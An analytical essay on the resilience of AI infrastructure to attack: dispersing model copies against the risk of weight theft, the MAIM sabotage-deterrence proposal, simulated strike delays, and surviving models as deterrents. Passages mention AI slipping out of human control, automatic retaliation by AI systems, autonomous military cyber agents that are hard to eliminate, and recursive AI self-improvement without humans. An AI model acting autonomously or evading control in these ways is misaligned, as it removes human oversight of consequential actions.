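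A large developer can use its research computing as a reserve for serving customers. Anthropic appears to spend less than a third of its computing budget on serving customers. If such a developer lost half of its chips, it could still serve every customer with the rest, provided those chips were suitable and it stopped most of its experiments and training. An attack on its inference sites might delay its next model but hardly affect people using the current one. A company that only hosts other people's models has no such reserve, and would have to turn customers away or move them to a smaller model.

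A model could also run on other companies' idle chips. In December 2025 Epoch AI suggested that a significant fraction of the world's AI chips could be idle for long periods. But a chip that is idle at night may be busy all day, and its owner would have to agree to share it. A model can also perform worse on an unfamiliar host. *How far behind are open models?* reports that bugs sometimes subtly reduce the quality of open models served by outside providers.

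How much capacity has to survive depends on what the owner needs it for. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees each use about 1 million output tokens a day, with 25 input tokens for each output token. At that ratio, it estimates that about 48,000 racks produce 6 billion output tokens per second.

6 billion ÷ 48,000 = 125,000 tokens per second per rack

125,000 × 86,400 seconds ÷ 1 million ≈ 10,800 people

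One surviving rack could thus keep a large government ministry working at the pace of a technology company, if the ministry spread its requests evenly over the day and K2.6 was good enough. K3 uses about three times as many weights per token, so a rack running it might serve 3,000 or 4,000 people. The 50 homes with gaming cards could serve only two people, because their 500 tokens per second have to cover input as well as output, which leaves about 20 output tokens per second.

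If a service with hundreds of millions of users lost 99 percent of its capacity, the model would still exist and answer as well as before, but nearly all users would get no answer.

### More copies, more chances of theft

The developer of a closed model has a reason not to scatter it. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model, and the developer can't take them back. The developer may not even find out about the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

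*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights and advises developers to keep all copies on a limited number of closely monitored systems. An owner who wanted a model to survive an attack would do nearly the opposite and spread copies across many systems.

A made-up example shows how the two aims conflict. Suppose that each site holding the weights has a 1 percent chance of theft each year, and that an enemy who attacks every site has a 50 percent chance of destroying each one:

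| Sites | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Chance that no copy survives an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | practically zero |

Ten copies are plenty to keep a closed model from disappearing, and going from 10 to 100 mostly adds risk of theft. Some of the ten can be encrypted files on drives in a safe, which are much harder to steal than weights in use on a server. Keeping the service going without much risk of theft is harder, because the owner needs enough running copies to do the work.

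Small sites are also likely to be less secure than large ones. A campus can afford guards and a security team, while a rack in a rented room depends on the landlord's locks and staff. American planners had the same difficulty securing mobile missiles.

Splitting a copy of a model across more machines makes it harder to steal but easier to disable. If 50 machines each hold a fiftieth of the layers, a thief who breaks into one gets 2 percent of the model, which is useless alone. But an attacker can stop that copy by disabling any one of the 50, unless the owner has spares.

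Open-weight models are the easiest to disperse because their weights don't have to be kept secret. Thousands of people can keep complete copies of K3, and nobody could destroy them all. But these models trail the frontier by several months. A developer under attack could in principle publish its best model, which would make the weights almost indestructible but would also give them to the attacker.

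### What scattered copies still share

Copies of a model in a hundred buildings can still fail together if they share a power grid. In April 2025 a blackout cut power to nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal for hours. A hundred servers spread across those two countries would have gone down at once, except those with their own generators. Backup power is easier to provide for a 15-kilowatt server, which needs only a small generator, than for a gigawatt campus, which needs a power station.

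Software can fail in the same way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world within hours. Operators tend to serve large models with the same few programs, such as vLLM and SGLang, so a flaw in one could disable copies in many countries without damaging a building. Owners can reduce the risk by running different software at different sites and updating the sites on different days, as AWS does with its zones.

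People also need a network to reach a server, and usually a working login system. Yandex's assistant depended on several such services, and some of its functions took weeks to return. Only a model on the user's own device avoids the problem entirely. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal. That model does only one task, but it would still work if every data center were offline.

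## What a strike on training sites would leave intact

An enemy that can't find every copy of a finished model can still try to stop its owner from training the next one. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, put forward the best-known proposal of this kind, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It concerns superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. They expect great powers to see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival, and to threaten to sabotage the project with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. If every project is open to sabotage, no country can count on winning a race, so each has a reason to hold back.

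### Why AI projects look easy to sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give several reasons to think the threat is real. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so big and hot that a developer can't easily bury them. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a developer would rather spend on staying ahead.

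The point about data centers fits what outsiders can see of the Memphis and Abilene campuses. Lax security is a different kind of weakness, because it makes model weights easy to steal but theft doesn't stop the owner from using them.

Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human help. Running such a fleet is inference, and its experiments can run in separate buildings, so a recursion may depend less on any one campus than pre-training does. This conclusion is based on how AI companies divide their computing, and Hendrycks and Khoja don't discuss it. An attacker who destroyed half the chips might slow a recursion a good deal, but destroying one campus wouldn't stop it.

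### Before, during and after a training run

Suppose a model needs 120 days of training on one campus. The developer also has a second site with half as many chips and sends it a checkpoint every day. If an attack destroys the campus, the remaining work takes twice as long:

Attack before the run: 120 days of work takes 240, so the model is 120 days late

Attack after 60 days: 60 days of work takes 120, so it is 60 days late

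Attack after 110 days: 10 days of work takes 20, so it is 10 days late

Attack after 120 days: the model is finished, and a copy is already at the second site

In each of the middle cases, the developer also loses up to a day of work since the last checkpoint. A developer with no second site would be much worse off, because it would have to wait for a replacement. Some frontier developers may well be in this position.

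The last attack still delays the next model and disrupts any experiments and service to customers running on the campus. But it doesn't affect the model that has just finished training unless the attacker can also find every copy.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, make some of the same points. Owners can rebuild data centers and move training to other facilities, and they may come to depend less on any particular site as training across several sites improves. Quieter sabotage has a similar limit. Developers watch a model's performance closely during pre-training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to the last good checkpoint, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence.)

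The end of a run is also less definite than the example suggests. A checkpoint from day 110 is already a working model, and probably a good one. After pre-training, a developer can run much of the reinforcement learning stage on scattered machines. So an attacker who wants to stop a particular model may have to act before pre-training ends, which could be months before the public hears of it.

### The pressure to strike early

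An attacker therefore gains less the longer it waits, so a government that takes the threat seriously has to choose between attacking early on poor evidence and attacking too late to matter. Even developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be, as MIRI points out, and a foreign government has to judge that from a distance.

That dilemma is an inference from the arithmetic above, but Hendrycks and Khoja accept something close to it. They write that poor visibility and the chance of sudden breakthroughs could push states to escalate early or by mistake. They add that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They answer that racing to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least offers ways to manage it, such as warnings,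 inspections and agreed limits.

The danger probably doesn't begin with MAIM, but a public threat to destroy training sites also gives developers a reason to copy checkpoints early and hide them, which would leave the attacker even less time to strike.

Sources disagree about how much time a rival would have to respond. MIRI thinks a recursion might go too fast for a rival to notice and act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. They also expect states to start with milder sabotage and escalate only if the rival carries on. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, likewise expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. Starting small makes sense for avoiding a war, but it is less effective at stopping a model, because a developer alerted by the first attack can send its checkpoint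 elsewhere. That takes little more than an hour for a file the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

A government might also see no deadline. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND, argues that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would hand one country total control. If he is right, finishing any one training run matters much less. China might even want the United States to finish first. Karl Mueller, also of RAND, suggests in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that Chinese leaders might let American companies do the pioneering work and then put the results to better use. A country with that plan would want to steal the finished model, so bombing the campus would be counterproductive.

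MIRI reaches the opposite conclusion and wants governments to draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in data centers. Outsiders can monitor both more easily than they can monitor a model's capabilities. An attack at that stage would also come before there were any weights to copy. But the government would have to justify striking a half-empty building years before anyone could be sure of the danger. And if developers learn to train across many smaller sites, a limit on the number of chips in one place will apply to fewer developers.

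Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that governments would launch missiles at data centers, because doing so seemed unacceptable. Iran, the United States, Russia and Ukraine have all attacked data centers since then, but each was already at war and none was trying to stop a superintelligence project. Mueller had pointed out that AI sites might be attacked in a war that started for another reason, such as one over Taiwan. The attacker in such a war wouldn't need to know how far along a training run was.

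### A simulation of the delay

A 2026 simulation estimates how much time an attacker could gain. It starts from the amount of "effective computing" needed to train a superintelligent system, which is the number of operations adjusted for better methods. A method that gets the same result with half the operations counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

The simulation then projects how much computing the United States and China will have. China starts with about 14 percent of the world total, and its share falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack, on the assumption that export controls and action against smuggling become more effective. Research progress also depends on computing, because researchers need chips for experiments. Finally, the simulation removes some of the chips and calculates how much later each country reaches the target.

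| Attack | Effect on the timetable |
|---|---|
| Destroy 50 to 90 percent of a country's present AI computing, once | Very small delay |
| Destroy only the factories that make and package advanced chips | Nearly ten times the delay at its peak, but much less once powerful models exist |
| Do both | Similar peak, but the attack stays useful for longer |
| Do both, then keep destroying 90 percent of new computing every month | Much longer delay |

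No attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years.

The small effect of destroying 90 percent of a country's chips is surprising, but simple arithmetic gives much the same answer. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing and its capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly the rate at which the world's has been growing:

Without an attack: 100 now, 250 after one year, 625 after two

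With 90 units destroyed: 10 now, 160 after one year, 535 after two

A year after the attack, the country has more computing power than it had before. It is about six months behind schedule at that point, but only two months behind a year later, because most of the chips it planned to use hadn't been made when the attack happened. For the same reason, destroying the chip factories works better early, and helps little once the country has installed most of the chips it needs.

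This assumes that new chips keep arriving and have somewhere to run. An attack on that scale would also destroy substations and grid connections, which can take years to replace, so the new chips might sit in warehouses. It would also frighten investors and insurers. The simulation's write-up acknowledges this and treats the results as a case in which the government pays for whatever private companies won't. Both problems could make the true delay longer.

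### How many targets, and who gets the surviving chips

In the simulation, an attacker would have to hit several dozen sites, some of them more than once. That count depends on companies continuing to put most of their new chips in very large clusters, and it may be too low even for late 2026. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks hold an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing, so destroying them all would probably leave about half of it working. Mazarr speaks of hundreds of targets each in the United States and China, and thinks neither country could hit that many in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

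The defender can also pool what is left. In the simulation, the government takes nine tenths of the country's surviving computing, gives it to the leading developer and tells that developer to spend all of it on research. This almost cancels the combined attack on data centers and factories. Suppose the leader had 15 percent of the country's computing before the attack and used two thirds of that for research and development:

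Before: 15 units, of which 10 go to research and development

After an attack that destroys 80 percent: 20 units survive, and 0.9 × 20 = 18 go to the leader's research

The attack would nearly double the computing available to the project it was meant to stop. The attacker would have to destroy about 89 percent of the country's AI computing to leave the project with less computing than it had before. Everyone outside the project, including banks, hospitals and ordinary users, would lose most of their AI services.

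But this arithmetic covers only the number of chips, not their location. After an attack on the largest campuses, the surviving chips would be of several makes and spread across many smaller buildings with different owners. They would suit experiments, reinforcement learning and fleets of AI researchers fairly well. Pre-training a frontier model on them would depend on methods like Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google has tested across regions only on a model of 12 billion weights. If that kind of training works badly on very large models or mixed chips, pooling would help the defender less than the simulation suggests.

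### Whether a delay is enough

MIRI argues that sabotage would probably only delay an AI project, though its main objection to MAIM is that MAIM lacks clear limits a rival could monitor. Hardware is hard to attack all at once when it is of different types, in many places and under different operators. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In war games about superintelligence that MIRI describes, players often secretly sabotaged each other. This slowed their work, but neither espionage nor missile strikes ever stopped it.

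If a strike can't stop a project, the attacker may have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project. RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, add that a government gains little by giving in to the threat of a strike, because the worst a strike can do is take away the AI program that the government would lose by stopping voluntarily.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM only has to delay the dangerous kind of development for some years, until governments can agree on inspections and limits, rather than prevent superintelligence forever. A developer that expects sabotage also has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research. If it hardens its sites and refuses to talk, it shows its rivals what it intends.

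By that standard, a delay of two or three years could be a success only if the time were useful, and the simulation's author doubts it would be. A country that had just been bombed would probably put its AI work under military control, in hardened, widely dispersed sites. That would make the next strike less effective than the first and inspections harder to agree on.

Delaney tries to put odds on the whole chain of events. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it will then resort to sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down:

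0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent

These are personal estimates, and treating them as largely independent is a simplification. Delaney thinks the United States might not back down, partly because training could continue underground or across several sites. But he also notes that computing is still very centralized, and that protecting it would take long enough for China to catch up.

### Is dispersal a safeguard or a provocation?

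Cold War planners thought missiles that could survive an attack made war less likely. Mazarr applies the same reasoning to AI. Nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to win by striking first, and he objects that MAIM instead makes the first strike the foundation of the system. He would have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and would hide, disperse and duplicate the American one so that nobody was tempted to strike it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI systems more resilient, to avoid disaster rather than to win the race.

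MAIM's supporters consider the same steps dangerous because they want every project to stay visible and exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI development in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. One reader defending MAIM in reply to Wildeford and Delaney suggested that states might agree to keep their computing centralized even if they no longer needed to. The same reader suggested that a country could threaten to attack a large underground data center during construction.

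Both sides have a point, and they disagree because they fear different things most. Making attacks look pointless helps if the greatest danger is a war over AI, but if the greatest danger is an unchecked race to superintelligence, a project that nobody can stop is the worst outcome. Mueller observes that a country can't maximize its protection and also reassure its rivals by staying vulnerable.

Neither side dwells on the risk that dispersing an AI program could itself provoke an attack. Dispersal takes years, and a rival that sees it begin and believes it will soon lose the ability to interfere has a reason to attack before the work is done. Soviet mobile missiles leaving their garages in a crisis would have created a similar incentive, but over hours instead of years.

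### Do surviving copies make a second-strike force?

Hendrycks and Khoja don't need an answer to this question, since in their scheme a state sabotages a project because it feels threatened, and retaliation plays no part. The question matters more to Mazarr, who wants an AI-age counterpart to guaranteed retaliation. Copies of a model could play that role only if they survived, received orders and could do harm the attacker couldn't accept, and if the attacker knew all this in advance.

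A trained model could easily survive a strike on training sites, since its owner can keep copies in several places and needs only a rack, or even one server, to run a large model.

The ability to give orders is harder to preserve than copies of a model. A copy needs a working network and people with the authority to use it. In the United States those people mostly work for private companies, and Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could effectively control an advanced system built by an American company. A government could remove the need for orders by letting the system respond on its own. Mueller mentions automatic retaliation as the extreme way to make a threat believable, and compares it to the doomsday machine that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined. But an advanced AI system might slip out of human control, whereas a nuclear warhead, as Wildeford and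 Delaney note, can't launch itself.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on harm. One missile that gets through can destroy a city, while a model that survives an attack can answer questions, write software and help an army plan, none of which would horrify an enemy in the same way. Cyberattacks are the usual suggestion for how AI could do more harm. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that autonomous military agents with copies spread across many networks would be very hard to eliminate. But such agents could still be unreliable, and nobody has shown that they could do nuclear-scale damage to a prepared opponent.

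Retaliating against the attacker's own AI industry wouldn't be enough either, because a country losing the race might gladly accept such an exchange. Mueller likens it to giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen. He thinks nuclear and conventional forces may do much to discourage a large attack on American data centers. Wildeford and Delaney also note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, expects advanced AI to leave nuclear deterrence in place. He reasons that AI may give countries new ways to hurt one another from a distance, but nuclear-armed states can already devastate each other.

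Surviving copies of an AI model might matter more to a country without nuclear weapons. It would have to rely on AI to do damage that nuclear states can already threaten, so the strength of its threat would depend on how much its enemy believed it.

That belief would be hard to create. Everyone knows that copies of an open-weight model exist, and a rival can download and test one, but it can't do that with a secret military model. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes major powers as closely tracking one another's AI, but a spy who learns that a model exists may still not learn what it can do. The model's owner could stage a demonstration, as nuclear powers did with test explosions. Unlike a nuclear test, though, a demonstration that shows an enemy how its computers are vulnerable helps the enemy protect them.

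Copies of today's models therefore meet the first condition and may meet the second, but they fall well short of the harm required. They are more a reason an attack might not achieve its purpose than a way to punish the attacker.

### How quickly a surviving model loses its value

A model that survives an attack still works as well as it did before, just as a missile from the 1970s can still destroy its target, but the model's owner may be competing with people who have newer models. The November 2025 essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* roughly equates ten times as much computing power with a lead of one to two years, or half to one generation of models. One generation is the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

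Take the longest delay in the simulation for a late attack, three years, and suppose that the rival keeps advancing at that pace:

If a tenfold increase is worth two years: 10^(3 ÷ 2) ≈ 30 times

If it is worth one year: 10^(3 ÷ 1) = 1,000 times

By the end, the surviving model would be comparable to one trained with 30 to 1,000 times less computing than the rival's newest model, a gap of about one and a half generations. No one has directly measured how fast a model loses its usefulness in this kind of contest, and the conversion is only a rule of thumb.

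The loss depends on what the model is used for. A ministry that uses it to translate documents would hardly be affected if another country had a newer one, but an army that uses it to find flaws in its own software before an enemy does could be in trouble within months.

The owner could also slow the decline. MIRI notes that developers can improve a model considerably after its initial training, through further training and better software around it, and much of that work doesn't need a campus. The owner might also steal a newer model, which Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely do under present security, or download one. The best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by roughly four to eight months, so a country that had lost all its training sites would fall no further behind than that as long as somebody abroad kept publishing new ones. It would still need chips to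 run them, and Delaney warns that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing with the United States even if both had the same models.

All of this assumes that only one side has lost its training sites. If each country attacked the other's sites, as players in MIRI's war games tended to do by quieter means, both would be left with the models they already had. Neither model would fall much further behind the other, and the country with more surviving chips to run copies of its model would have the advantage.
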